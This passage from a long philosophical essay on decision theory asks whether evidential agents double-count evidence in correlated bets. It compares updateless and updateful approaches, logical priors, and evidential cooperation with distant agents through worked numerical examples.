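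That seems right about the arithmetic, but the updateless remedy is harder to accept for proofs. In the calculator bet, an updateless agent gives weight to the possibility that X is false, and X may well be false. An updateless agent that has proved Y1 has to give weight to the row in which only Y2 is true, even though it knows that Y1 is true and, if Y1 is a theorem, that no possible world makes it false. Yet leaving that row out of the ex ante sum doubles the limit again.

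### An agent without a complete prior

An updateless agent needs a prior that covers everything it might have to decide about. Finnveden says in a 2026 shortform post that he has no such prior. He can give a credence when asked, but if he defined his prior as whatever he would answer after a minute's thought, the answers would contradict one another.

Even small contradictions between probabilities leave the updateless calculation without a definite result. Suppose someone gives Y1 a probability of 50% and X a probability of 25%, but gives 35% to "Y1 is true and Y2 is false" and 35% to "Y2 is true and Y1 is false". If they use the 35% directly, their limit for betting on X is 0.25/0.35, or about 71 cents. If they instead subtract 25% from 50% to get the probability that only Y1 is true, their limit is 1 dollar.

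Full coherence may be out of reach for any agent with limited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives several versions of the axiom about certainties. The strictest requires a credence of 1 in every necessary truth, so anyone who gives a true theorem a probability of 50% is incoherent. The mildest requires it only in the truths of propositional logic. This allows doubt about Y1, but an agent with limited time would still have to recognise every propositional truth, however long.

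So a bounded agent has to reason to make its prior usable, by noticing contradictions, working out consequences and deciding which answers to give up. This reasoning changes its credences in mathematical claims, and the two-theorem case seems to show that it shouldn't base decisions on credences changed in this way. Finnveden would like an account of reasoning that can build or repair a prior without double counting, but he doesn't know of one. He allows that the fault may lie with EDT or with the idea of deciding from a prior. He also says that he has a better sense of his beliefs than of his prior, which is awkward if EDT requires him to act on the prior.

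### When a bad prior does lasting damage

In simple bets, the choice of prior hardly matters because evidence eventually outweighs it. An updateless agent that starts with an unjustified 10% credence in X will risk up to 11 dollars after one calculator shows "true", and up to 1,089 dollars after two independent displays.

The hope fails when an act in one situation affects what happens in a situation the evidence has ruled out. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd for tails and even for heads. An updateless agent whose prior gives each parity 50% will pay the 100 dollars even after computing that the digit is odd, no matter how many times it checks. Unlike a coin, the digit could not have come out differently, so there is no possible world in which the agent gets the 10,000 dollars.

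*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* calls this kind of loss an "acausal tax". It argues that people who build an updateless agent and care only about this universe should not want to accept the loss unless the agent's prior is close to their own beliefs. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* adds that priors which capture nothing about reality are just mistaken beliefs, and that an agent with sufficiently mistaken beliefs may never discover that they are wrong.

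Finnveden has another reason to think the prior matters. If an EDT agent should cooperate with distant agents based on its prior, then how much it promotes any set of values may depend mainly on how common those values are under that prior, and no later observation would correct a poor estimate of this.

### Must correlated agents start from the same beliefs?

One reply in the thread tries to identify beliefs that an agent can safely include in its prior. Suppose an agent needs certain beliefs before it can reason as EDT requires. Someone who has proved Y1 regards people who have proved only Y2 as correlated with them, so those people must be able to reason the same way without knowing Y1. Y1 therefore can't be one of the necessary beliefs. Both groups must hold every necessary belief, and a belief that all correlated agents hold from the start can't make the number of bettors vary. The agent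 could therefore include the necessary beliefs in its prior without counting them twice.

Finnveden answers that this works only if all correlated EDT agents have the same core of starting beliefs, which he finds implausible. Two agents might start from different sets of beliefs, each sufficient for reasoning, and still make similar decisions. He cites one design for a bounded reasoner that builds its prior from a limited set of sentences chosen because they seem relevant. The choice is fairly arbitrary, so different agents would probably choose different sentences.

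In the two-theorem case, suppose that half of the agents have a starting set from which they can settle only Y1, and the other half have one from which they can settle only Y2. If both statements are true, all the agents begin with a credence of 50% in X. If only one is true, only half of them do. An agent that begins with Y1 settled and takes its choice as evidence about both groups will again risk 2 dollars to win 1, although it has never updated on anything.

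Nobody can make a diachronic Dutch book against this agent, because its credences never change. Finnveden still considers the double count a bad sign, and suspects that the agent avoids a Dutch book only because the design computes the whole prior at the start. A realistic agent would have to keep refining its prior, and its bets could then be inconsistent over time. But the objection is somewhat weaker here, because the average loss of 25 cents appears only from a standpoint where both theorems are unsettled, and none of these agents ever occupied it. Someone who doubts that an earlier self's standpoint matters has even less reason to care about a standpoint that no earlier self held.

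The person who made this reply also thinks that basic questions about bounded reasoners are still open, so causation could turn out to be essential for an agent to get started, but they guess that it won't.

### New possibilities and old ones

Clifton helped formulate open-minded updatelessness, a proposal that lets an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, or when it reflects on the principles for choosing priors. Ordinary evidence never changes the prior.

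Clifton's example resembles a game of chicken. An agent plans never to swerve, without considering that its opponent might be a "crazy" type who will never swerve either. Once it thinks of such opponents, it asks what it would have planned if it had considered them from the beginning, and here the answer is to swerve. Clifton argues that revising the plan this way doesn't expose the agent to manipulation as updating can, because others gain a reason to tell it about a possibility only if it would have wanted to consider that possibility in advance.

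The proposal gives the right answer in the two-theorem case as long as proving a theorem is different from thinking of one. The agent had both statements in mind all along, so proving Y1 doesn't change its prior, and its limit stays at 1 dollar. But finding a proof often means thinking of something new, such as an intermediate result. If merely thinking of that result changes the agent's prior for Y1, then people who think of the result needed to prove Y1 end up with different priors from people who think of the one needed for Y2, and the limit goes back to 2 dollars. Finnveden finds the proposal hard to assess for much the same reason, since he doesn't know how a growth in awareness is supposed to work mechanically.

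### Soto's priors from logical inductors

Martín Soto has tried to construct a usable prior with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Soto proposes running the inductor for a finite time, then making updateless decisions from the probabilities it has reached. These probabilities won't be fully coherent, but Finnveden suggests that some minimum level of coherence may be enough to justify reasoning ex ante.

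If all the copies use the same inductor and stop it before it settles either theorem, they still assign about 50% to each of Y1 and Y2 and bet at fair odds. The reasoning that produced the prior does no harm, because all the copies share its results.

It is hard to decide when to stop the inductor. Stopping very early gives a poor prior, but after a long run the inductor will have settled questions about which the agent might have wanted to remain uncertain. In the version of counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays only if its prior for "even" is above 1/101, or about 1%. If the inductor has already computed the digit as odd, the agent refuses to pay.

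Soto argues that letting the agent use only the information that turns out to be helpful doesn't solve the problem, because the same problem arises in choosing which information to use. If the procedure for choosing depends on all the information, the agent has already lost the advantage of being updateless, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a fixed prior. Agents that stop their inductors at different points could also end up with different theorems settled, which brings back Finnveden's objection about different starting beliefs.

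Logical inductors suggest a looser standard for bounded agents. Such an agent may sometimes lose to a Dutch book, as long as a bookmaker with limited computing power can't make it keep losing forever. Updateful EDT fails even this standard if the agent keeps betting the same way. The bets of May 2026 cost each copy an average of 10 cents per pair of theorems, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know which theorems are true and will never run out of pairs.

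### Estimating what an ideal agent would do

Clifton also supports an "ideal reflection principle", under which an agent does whatever it expects an ideal agent to value most. If the ideal agent is updateless, the real one should estimate the expected utilities that the ideal agent would calculate from its prior. The real agent then doesn't have to write that prior down. Clifton admits that it's very unclear how to form such estimates, but says that it would be just as unclear if the ideal agent updated.

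The principle alone does not prevent double-updating. Suppose the ideal agent ignores observations but knows all of mathematics. It would value the policy of betting on X at $N$ if both theorems are true and at $-NL/2$ if only one is. Someone who has proved Y1 considers "both" and "only Y1" equally likely, so their estimate is

$$\tfrac12 N - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{N}{2}L$$

This is the updateful agent's own calculation, and it gives the same limit of 2 dollars. If the ideal agent keeps assigning each theorem a probability of 50%, it values the policy at $\tfrac{N}{4}(1-L)$, and anyone who defers to it has a limit of 1 dollar. Someone who thought the two ideals equally likely to be right would average the two values and have a limit of 1.50 dollars. So a bounded agent can use the principle to handle its uncertainty about the right prior, but it still needs a view on whether that prior should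 include mathematical knowledge.

### Leaving the prior until later

One reply in the thread accepts updatelessness about both observations and logic, but leaves the choice of prior for later. Its writer thinks that for now people need only believe that it is generally good for agents in the prior to achieve their goals, and that it is right to cooperate with distant agents who reason similarly. They can then keep their options open, lie and betray less, and be merciful to the weak, without knowing what the prior looks like. Far in the future, with superintelligent advisers and a long time to reflect, their successors could work out the prior before deciding how to use the resources of the universe.

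Finnveden likes the general strategy of keeping options open, but he wants to know sooner whether there is information people should avoid because learning it could harm them, and whom they should cooperate with and how much. More importantly, the plan assumes that long reflection can construct the right prior, but reflection itself seems to involve updating, which was the difficulty in the first place.

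The participant expects reflection to lead to some elegant construction that makes a person's past opinions irrelevant. A five-year-old might not know whether Austria and Australia are the same country, but nobody thinks the child should later give weight to worlds in which they are the same. The model for such a construction is the Solomonoff prior, which favours possible worlds that a shorter computer program can generate. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a world takes 20 more bits to describe in one language than in another, its weight differs by a factor of about a million. Clifton raises this problem for a related prior that treats all programs of a given length equally. He thinks it would be less arbitrary to spread probability evenly over whatever is most basic in explaining the world, perhaps the positions and momenta of particles in Newtonian physics.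 Where priors come from is still an open question, and David Matolcsi begins a 2026 series of essays with it in *Probabilities are not the right concept*.

Finnveden replies that anyone who adopts such a construction has to be persuaded by logical arguments about what it should be and what it implies. Being persuaded in this way is logical updating, so a bookmaker could exploit it. The participant doubted that any real bookmaker could. If an important event depended on someone's bet about the billionth digit of pi, for example, people could easily imagine the same history with a different digit, and they would probably agree on how much weight to give each version. The participant expected any bet a bookmaker could devise to involve similarly simple alternatives.

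They later withdrew this reply because they decided that, for some theorems, it may be impossible to make sense of a world in which the theorem is false, or to agree with anyone there about a fair prior. They now doubt that updateful EDT gets either the two-theorem case or the calculator bet wrong, because the agent's choice is also evidence about how people elsewhere in the universe bet on quite different questions.

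## Why might an updateful agent still choose what is best in advance?

The participant who doubted that updateful EDT gets these bets wrong still accepts updating. In their view, an updateful agent has a reason of its own to bet as it would have wanted to ex ante. Finnveden restated the argument and thinks it may be right. It has four steps:

1. The agent's way of deciding is evidence about how a great many distant agents decide, including agents whose dilemmas have nothing to do with its own.
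2. The agent has updated on everything it has seen, but it has seen nothing of those dilemmas. Its beliefs about them are still the ones it would have had ex ante.
3. By its own present beliefs, then, it should hope that those agents bet by ex ante value.
4. It gets evidence that they do by betting that way itself.

The calculator bet looked good to the agent because it counted only the copies betting on X. Elsewhere, people are betting on other statements. The agent has no idea which of those statements are true, so learning that everyone accepts such bets would be bad news.

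### The atomic number of iron

Iron's atomic number, the number of protons in its nucleus, is 26, but the participant says they would have been roughly undecided between 26 and 27 before looking it up. Suppose that, in the two-theorem case, Y1 is the claim that the number is 26 rather than 27, and Y2 is some other claim that seems equally uncertain. Half the copies look up Y1 and half look up Y2, and those who confirm their claim may bet that both are true. As before, an updateful EDT agent that has confirmed Y1 drops the row in which only Y2 is true, and so risks too much.

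An updateless agent puts the row back, and so gives weight to a world where iron has 27 protons. The participant doesn't know whether such a world could contain life. Arguably there is no such world, because an element with 27 protons is cobalt.

But a game-master somewhere else may have asked whether iron's atomic number is 25 rather than 26. In that game the first claim is false, and if the second is true, only the people who looked up the second can bet, and they lose. Those people occupy the missing row. In a large universe they really exist, so an agent can care about their losses without imagining iron with an extra proton.

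The agent knows the atomic number of iron as well as anyone, but it doesn't know which wrong answer a distant game-master paired with the right one, or which of the two answers people there may bet on. Learning more chemistry or proving more theorems would not remove this kind of ignorance.

### A reward that depends on an impossible case

Finnveden's restatement uses a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on iron's atomic number instead of a coin flip. The predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. It explains that if the number had been 27, it would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, as long as it predicted that the agent would pay when the number is 26. The agent knows that the number is 26, so it will never receive the 10,000 dollars. If it considers only this encounter, it should refuse.

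However, other predictors may be running the same scheme with other facts. In about half of these encounters, the fact favours the person, who will receive 10,000 dollars if the predictor concludes that they would have paid had the fact been different. A different fact may be as impossible as iron with 27 protons, but the predictor's conclusion still depends on how the person makes decisions, and the agent's own payment is evidence about that.

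Suppose there are $K$ such encounters, with one person in each, and the agent's paying raises by $\rho$ the probability that each of these people is disposed to pay. To an impartial agent, paying is worth

$$-100 + \rho K\left(\tfrac12 \times 10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times 100\right) = -100 + 4{,}950\,\rho K$$

dollars, which is positive once $\rho K$ is above about 0.02. If $\rho$ is 1%, three distant encounters are enough.

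It makes no difference that the distant facts were true or false all along. Oesterheld (2017) similarly argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that someone who doesn't know how the original coin landed still gains by committing to pay, even if it landed long ago.

### How much correlation the argument needs

The calculator bet requires a little more correlation. The numbers here are only an illustration, because nobody knows how many distant bets there are or how closely people's decisions match. Suppose $K$ other groups of $N$ people face calculator bets on Christiano's terms, and each group's bet concerns a fact unrelated to X and to the other groups' facts. Let $\rho$ now be how much the agent's accepting raises the probability that each person in those groups accepts.

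For its own group, the agent values accepting at about +0.88$N$, the double-updated figure. For each other group it uses the ex ante figure, −4.5$N$, multiplied by $\rho$. The total is

$$0.88N - 4.5\,\rho K N$$

which is negative once $\rho K$ is above about 0.2. With a correlation of 1%, 20 distant groups are enough to make the agent decline. With a correlation of one in a million, it takes about 195,000. The same threshold applies to the other side of the wager, which wins 1,000 dollars if X is false. The agent used to refuse that bet although it was good ex ante, and above a $\rho K$ of about 0.2 it accepts.

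Refusing one very bad bet is easier than getting the odds exactly right. If the distant groups face the same stakes as the agent, the most it will risk to win 1 dollar is

$$L = \frac{0.9801 + 0.495\,\rho K}{0.0001 + 0.005\,\rho K}$$

In the two-theorem case, when the choices within each group match perfectly, the limit is $(2 + \rho K)/(1 + \rho K)$.

| $\rho K$ | Limit in the calculator case | Limit in the two-theorem case |
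|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9,801 dollars | 2 dollars |
| **0.2** | 981 dollars | 1.83 dollars |
| **1** | 289 dollars | 1.50 dollars |
| **10** | 118 dollars | 1.09 dollars |
| **100** | 101 dollars | 1.01 dollars |
| **Correct limit ex ante** | 99 dollars | 1 dollar |

The agent's own group always makes the limit slightly too high, but the error shrinks as $\rho K$ grows. The bets of May 2026 stop working at a fairly low $\rho K$. The agent valued the second bet at +0.05$N$ for its own group, but the bet's ex ante value is −0.125$N$, so the agent refuses it once $\rho K$ is above 0.4.

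$\rho K$ can be very large. Suppose every history happens somewhere, with a frequency equal to its probability, and the bookmaker picks his statement at random from a list of a million. Then besides the group that bets on X, there are 999,999 others of about the same size, whose members differ from the agent in little except the statement they typed into the calculator. The choice of statement should hardly affect how someone decides what odds to accept, so $\rho$ is close to 1 for these groups and $\rho K$ is close to a million. The agent's limit is then 99 dollars to the nearest cent, even without counting strangers such as the farmer with the frost warning.

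### The same bet for a different reason

An updateless agent refuses the 1,000-dollar bet because it still gives the possibility that X is false its prior weight of 50%. The updateful agent is 99% confident of X and expects its own group to do well by accepting. It also refuses, because accepting would be evidence of larger losses elsewhere, in bets on statements that are false.

This reason avoids some of the objections to updatelessness. DiGiovanni objected that updateless agents act on a prior they have given up, and Finnveden said that he has a better sense of his beliefs than of his prior. Here the agent uses only its current beliefs. It also doesn't need to decide how much weight to give a world in which a proven theorem is false. It does need to estimate how often the statements in distant bets are true, which is a hard but ordinary question about the actual universe.

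The two agents can choose different limits. Suppose game-masters like to ask about odd-sounding claims, so that only 40% of the statements in such bets are true. An updateless agent whose prior for X was 50% keeps its limit of 99 dollars. If $\rho K$ is large, the updateful agent moves to a limit of about 66 dollars, because it would like the distant bettors to use that limit.

The argument doesn't apply to a selfish agent, since it doesn't care what distant people win or lose. If asked for 100 dollars because of iron's atomic number, an updateful selfish agent refuses, while an updateless selfish agent with an even prior pays. An impartial updateful agent also goes back to double-updating if it becomes convinced that nobody else faces a comparable bet. Finnveden finds the argument unsatisfying because it depends on what the universe happens to contain.

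The participant still hopes to trade one day with people in logically impossible worlds, if the idea makes sense. The participant now treats this as a separate project and thinks people may not need to be updateless in the meantime.

### What the agent must not know

The argument relies on the agent not knowing two things. It doesn't know whether the distant statements are true, so it judges those bets ex ante. It also doesn't know how the distant people will choose, so its own choice can be evidence about their choices. Oesterheld discusses both under the slogan "lack of knowledge is evidential power", which he adapts from Paul Almond.

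He illustrates the second kind with a game for 20 people who reason alike and care only about their own money. Each sends in a card marked C or D. Sending C gives every other player 2 dollars, and sending D gives the sender 5 dollars. Each player gets 38 dollars if everyone sends C and 5 dollars if everyone sends D. A player who treats her own choice as evidence about the others' choices sends C.

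On the way, however, a postal worker who has learned to predict the players almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 will send D. Her choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she changes her card to D. The postal worker gives the other players similar predictions, which is why nearly all of them send D. Each player is better off using the information than ignoring it, but the group would have done better without it.

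Nothing like this can happen to the calculator agent, because the other groups are too far away for any signal from them to reach it. Nobody can tell it how those groups are betting or whether their statements are true.

Nearer agents might eventually learn about one another, and an agent might also learn that it reasons less like the others than it thought. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers what an EDT agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite how it makes decisions. He argues that its successor would try to benefit the agents its predecessor was correlated with at the moment of rewriting, and would keep looking for evidence about who they were. It would not cooperate because of new correlations. An agent that relied on distant correlations could therefore preserve its policy through later discoveries, if it rewrote itself before making them.

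### Do distant agents share a way of deciding?

The first step of the argument is that a choice in one dilemma is evidence about choices in others. People make such inferences every day. In Oesterheld's example, Anna injures her right arm and bandages it. If Bob then injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, rather than his right arm or Anna's. We match the two cases by the reason for the act, which is to stop the bleeding.

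Matching by reasons suggests how the calculator agent should describe its choice. If it accepts a 1,000-dollar bet on X because the display makes X likely and would mean there are many winners, its choice is evidence that someone whose calculator supports a different statement will bet too much on that statement, but hardly evidence that other people will bet on X.

If the calculator agent makes an exception for its own statement X because X is probably true, agents elsewhere can do the same for their own statements. The agent therefore has little reason to hope that it can double-update on X alone while everyone else bets by ex ante value. Oesterheld describes a similar case, in which a player called Dennis would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because that would be best for Dennis. Another player, Dana, has the same reason to exempt Dana.

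The same principle limits how many agents count. Oesterheld points out that acting for a reason gives you no evidence about people who don't know of that reason or don't accept it. An agent that refuses the calculator bet because of distant correlations therefore learns nothing about bettors who follow CDT. This weakens the argument only slightly, because CDT agents that update never square the likelihood ratio anyway. But the agent also learns less about EDT agents who double-update and have never thought about distant dilemmas, whose losses it would most like to prevent.

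A commenter under the FAQ *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises a related difficulty. If an agent is similar to someone else until it starts reasoning about their similarity, and the other person never does, that reasoning may break the correlation it relies on. The agent therefore has to ask whether its whole reasoning process, including its thoughts about correlation, resembles the other person's.

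An agent also cannot measure $\rho$. Oesterheld notes that correlation between decisions makes sense here only as a matter of credence. If two exact copies repeatedly made the same decision, their choices would show no statistical correlation, because they would never vary. An agent never finds out what it would have learned by choosing differently, or how the distant people chose. One careful reasoner could settle on a correlation of 1% and another on one in a billion, without either encountering evidence to correct them.

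A very small $\rho$ may still be large enough. Oesterheld allows that 99.99% of agents may not be correlated with us when they decide whether to cooperate. If a billion correlated agents remain, and our cooperating makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers can look like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an astronomically large but very unlikely reward. Oesterheld thinks correlated decisions are usually different. If a box holds a million balls and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, many small and mostly independent correlations make a large total effect likely. The analogy with the balls fails if there is a 1% chance that the agent's reasoning matches everyone's and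 a 99% chance that it matches no one's. An agent that maximises expected utility would treat both cases the same way, but in the second it would probably give up its own group's winnings for nothing.

### Agents with other values

Most research on distant correlations concerns cooperation between agents who want different things. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* defines evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) as a way for agents to get more of what they value by cooperating with others across the universe, without causal interaction. According to *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Oesterheld introduced the idea in his 2017 paper as "multiverse-wide superrationality".

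In one of his examples, an agent wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can do 1 more unit of good by its own standards, or 100 units by the standards of agents elsewhere who also value things like art and science. Another agent, which cares mainly about art, lives in a world full of art and suffering, and could relieve much of the suffering with little loss to its own goals. If the two reason alike, the first agent's generosity is evidence of the second's, and both do better by their own standards. Neither has to simulate the other or know that the other specifically exists.

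It is harder to say what cooperation requires when the agents' values and options differ. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents who are uncertain about one another's values and circumstances must settle on a compromise. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in the agents' options make ECL irrelevant. It answers that agents can share one abstract decision, a commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with, even if their resulting acts differ. A commenter calls this assumption a huge crux and is unconvinced.

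Betting avoids much of this. Anyone who knows the odds of their own bet can get a definite limit from the rule "bet by ex ante value", and people who share the agent's values have nothing to bargain over. If a distant bettor has different values, the agent needs a further reason to care whether that bettor wins. Impartial values may provide one, and if they don't, ECL might.

This difference also matters for an objection to ECL. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suggests that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This would be a serious problem for ECL, because an agent gains nothing from a compromise with people who already want what it wants. But it only slightly weakens the argument about bets, because the near-copies who typed other statements into their calculators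 share the agent's values, and the agent doesn't want them to lose money.

### Agents that do the opposite

The argument would reverse if the agent's accepting the bet were evidence that distant people were refusing it. With $\rho K$ at −1, for example, the agent would value the 1,000-dollar bet at about +5.4$N$.

Oesterheld gives a mathematical reason why negative correlations can't add up to very much. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. So three agents can't all be opposites of one another, although they could all be alike. For larger numbers, write 1 if an agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The variance of the total can't be negative, and from this it follows that the average covariance between two of $n$ agents is at least

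$$-\frac{1}{4(n-1)}$$

while it can be as high as 1/4. In the calculator case, one can treat each group of $N$ copies as a single agent, so that there are $K + 1$ of them. If each is as likely to accept as to refuse, then $\rho K$ is at least −1 for an average group, and it could be as high as $K$.

The bound holds only for an average agent, and −1 is already enough to defeat the argument, so it still matters whether the correlation is positive or negative. Oesterheld argues for expecting a positive correlation, starting from a guess that 0.1% of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate. Almost anyone who learned that a randomly chosen one of these agents cooperates would raise that estimate slightly, whereas an agent that believed in negative correlation would have to lower it. Some unusual minds may reason as we do and then invert the result, but evolution is unlikely to produce many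 of them.

An agent could also deliberately make itself the opposite of everyone else, hoping to refuse while they cooperate. Oesterheld thinks this gains it nothing. If others were uncorrelated with it beforehand, the change doesn't influence them, so it could have refused without changing itself. If they were positively correlated with it, they will probably make the same change.

A critic of MacAskill and colleagues raises a different worry. Intelligence seems compatible with almost any goal, so there may be as many evil twins, with opposite values, as good ones. MacAskill and colleagues had replied that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. The critic answers that if an agent has no idea which kind is more common, its expected gain from the twins' choices is still zero. The critic later accepted that good twins are probably more common, because evolution may favour broadly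 similar values in different places and an agent's values may be connected with how it makes decisions.

Evil twins, correlated bettors with the opposite values, would reduce the stakes of distant bets but need not change whether the loss exceeds the gain. Suppose 60% of correlated bettors share the agent's values and 40% are evil twins, both among those betting on X and among those betting on other statements. The gain of 0.88$N$ and the loss of 4.5$\rho KN$ both shrink to a fifth of their size, so the loss still exceeds the gain only when $\rho K$ is above about 0.2. If the split is exactly even, both vanish and the agent has only its own bet to consider, which it refuses at a credence of 99% in X. Evil twins weaken the argument only if they are more common among the distant bettors than among those who bet on X.

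### The Evidentialist's Wager

Someone who doubts that evidential links should count may still have to consider them. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. They call this the Evidentialist's Wager.

They support hedging with two cases. In the first, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains a million doses of a cure, and the other box holds a stick of gum. According to CDT, only the gum is at stake, and most people would leave it. In the second, the other box openly holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds either a million doses plus the gum or nothing. Now only the gum is at stake according to EDT, because an agent expects about a million doses either way, and it seems right to take both boxes. CDT recommends taking both boxes in each case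 and EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, so neither theory explains why intuitions switch, but hedging does.

They admit that hedging raises its own problems. An agent unsure which decision theory is right may also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. It should also give some credence to the view that one should just follow the theory one finds most likely.

In the charitable Newcomb case, an agent with only 1% credence in EDT should hedge by taking one box only if EDT's stakes grow by a factor of 11.25. The case includes 1,025 other agents because, with a correlation of 1%, that many increase the stakes by this factor.

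The same reasoning has an awkward consequence in the calculator case. Suppose an impartial agent that updates has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT. Under CDT, it should refuse the 1,000-dollar bet, which would lose it $9.01 on average. Under EDT, if it ignores distant dilemmas, it should accept, for an expected gain of $0.88 per copy. Weighted by credence, the loss and the total gain balance at about 1,014 copies. With more copies, the agent takes a bet that is wrong by both CDT and the ex ante standard. Hedging would thus lead even people who are nearly certain that EDT is false to act on double-updating.

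Distant dilemmas prevent this if there are enough of them. Once $\rho K$ exceeds about 0.2, refusing is also the best choice under EDT, so the agent refuses however it divides its credence between the two theories.

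## When would distant correlations fail to prevent double-updating?

An updateful EDT agent that refuses the calculator bet does so because of people elsewhere who are betting on other statements. Finnveden finds this unsatisfying. He considers it a contingent fact that most dilemmas are small and the universe is large, which makes the wish to avoid bad news from elsewhere outweigh what the agent expects its own group to win. Those expected winnings still count and always favour double-updating, so if the agent learned that a decision was "high-stakes enough and universal enough", EDT might well require it to make an exception and double-update.

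### How important one decision has to be

The agent valued accepting at 0.88$N$ dollars for its own group and at −4.5$\rho KN$ for $K$ distant groups, where $\rho$ is how much its accepting raises the probability that each of their members accepts. Suppose now that its own bet is $s$ times larger than each distant one, so that it wins $s$ dollars or loses 1,000$s$. The total becomes

$$0.88\,sN - 4.5\,\rho K N$$

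and the agent accepts once $s$ is above about 5.1$\rho K$. With a $\rho K$ of 10, its bet has to be 51 times larger than the others. If the bookmaker picked his statement from a list of a million, so that $\rho K$ is close to a million, each person in the agent's group would have to be risking about 5.1 billion dollars to win 5.1 million, while everyone else was still risking 1,000 to win 1.

The number 5.1 applies only to odds of 1,000 to 1. A bet only slightly worse than fair costs the distant groups little, so the agent accepts it at a much smaller $s$.

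| Dollars risked to win 1 | Average loss per copy, ex ante | The agent accepts if $s$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| **200** | 0.51 dollars | 0.53$\rho K$ |
| **1,000** | 4.51 dollars | 5.1$\rho K$ |
| **5,000** | 24.51 dollars | 51$\rho K$ |
| **9,000** | 44.51 dollars | 556$\rho K$ |

The protection therefore weakens gradually as a decision becomes more important. When $s$ equals $\rho K$, the agent still refuses the 1,000-dollar bet, but it will risk up to 289 dollars to win 1, though it should risk at most 99.

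For distant correlations to fail, the stakes of the agent's decision have to be high compared with those of the other decisions it is linked to. High stakes alone are not enough, because if the bookmaker raised the stakes on every statement in his list, $s$ would still be 1. Most high-stakes decisions have counterparts elsewhere with equally high stakes.

### When everyone faces the same fact

A universal decision turns on one fact common to the whole universe, and correlated agents face it throughout. Suppose that all bets are the same size again, but that a share $f$ of the distant groups are also betting on X after their calculators show "true". The agent has evidence about X, so it no longer judges those groups' bets ex ante. It expects them to win for the same double-updated reason that it expects its own group to win. Accepting is now worth

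$$0.88N(1 + f\rho K) - 4.5N(1-f)\rho K$$

When $\rho K$ is large, this is positive if $f$ is above about 84%.

When all the distant bets were about other facts, a bigger universe better protected the agent from double-updating, because each new group added to the expected loss. When most groups bet on X, new groups mainly add to the expected gain. If the mix of bets stays the same, doubling the universe doubles both the expected gain and the expected loss, which leaves the agent's choice almost unchanged.

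Distant correlations also fail to prevent double-updating only if people whose evidence points the other way don't face a mirror-image bet linked to the agent's choice. If they do, a link of only about 9% makes the agent's expected result on X itself negative, so it refuses however important or universal the decision is. Many large choices have such a mirror image. Suppose every civilisation must either use its stars' energy early or save it, and some physical constant determines which is better. Civilisations that measure a high value and those that measure a low one are then both staking their future on their own measurement. The condition is met when acting is risky, doing nothing is safe, and only one reading gives anyone a reason to act.

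### A parameter that every civilisation measures

Suppose a physical parameter has the same value everywhere, either high or low, with a prior probability of 50% each. Each of $N$ civilisations measures it once. The measurements are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. A civilisation that reads "high" can build a new kind of engine. If the parameter is high, the engine produces 1 unit of value. If the parameter is low, the engine fails disastrously and destroys 100 units. A civilisation that reads "low" has no reason to build, so it has nothing to decide.

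A civilisation that cared only about itself would value building at 0.95 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05 and decline. An impartial civilisation that follows updateful EDT adds up over everyone who got the reading "high". There are 0.95$N$ of them if the parameter is high and 0.05$N$ if it is low, so building is worth

$$0.95 \times 0.95N - 0.05 \times 0.05N \times 100 \approx +0.65N$$

Ex ante, the same policy is worth

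$$0.5 \times 0.95N - 0.5 \times 0.05N \times 100 \approx -2.03N$$

The likelihood ratio is 19. The civilisation should therefore accept a possible loss of up to 19 units, but it accepts up to 361.

To include the rest of the universe, suppose that these civilisations also face many other decisions with the same odds, each about an unrelated and still unknown fact. Let $w$ be the combined size of those decisions relative to the engine, discounted for any weaker correlation. Building is then worth about 0.65$N$ − 2.03$wN$. The number of civilisations cancels out, so the civilisation builds if $w$ is below about 0.32.

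The other decisions can have higher stakes than the engine and still not prevent double-updating, because their stakes are discounted by the strength of the correlation. If they have ten times the engine's stakes but the correlation with them is only a fiftieth as strong, $w$ is 0.2 and the civilisation builds the engine.

The correlation might well be that weak, because a choice is evidence mainly about other choices made for the same reasons. If a civilisation adopts the rule "double-update only on decisions that are universal and extremely important", that is good evidence about how others treat universal decisions, but much weaker evidence about how they bet on arithmetic. Even a large number of small dilemmas would then barely affect $w$, which would depend mostly on the number of other universal decisions of similar importance.

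Even one other parameter would be enough to prevent double-updating, unless the civilisation had already measured it and got "high". Suppose a second, independent parameter determines whether a second engine works, with the same numbers, and that choosing to build one engine is equally good evidence about both. If the civilisation hasn't measured the second parameter, it values the policy of building on any "high" reading at 0.65 − 2.03 = −1.37 units per civilisation and declines. If it has measured the second parameter and got "low", the value falls to −4.05, because it now thinks that everyone who builds the second engine is probably making a mistake. If both readings are "high", the policy looks worth +1.31 and it builds. With a dozen such parameters, about half the readings would normally be "low", so the civilisation would decline even after measuring all of them.

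### The presumptuous philosopher

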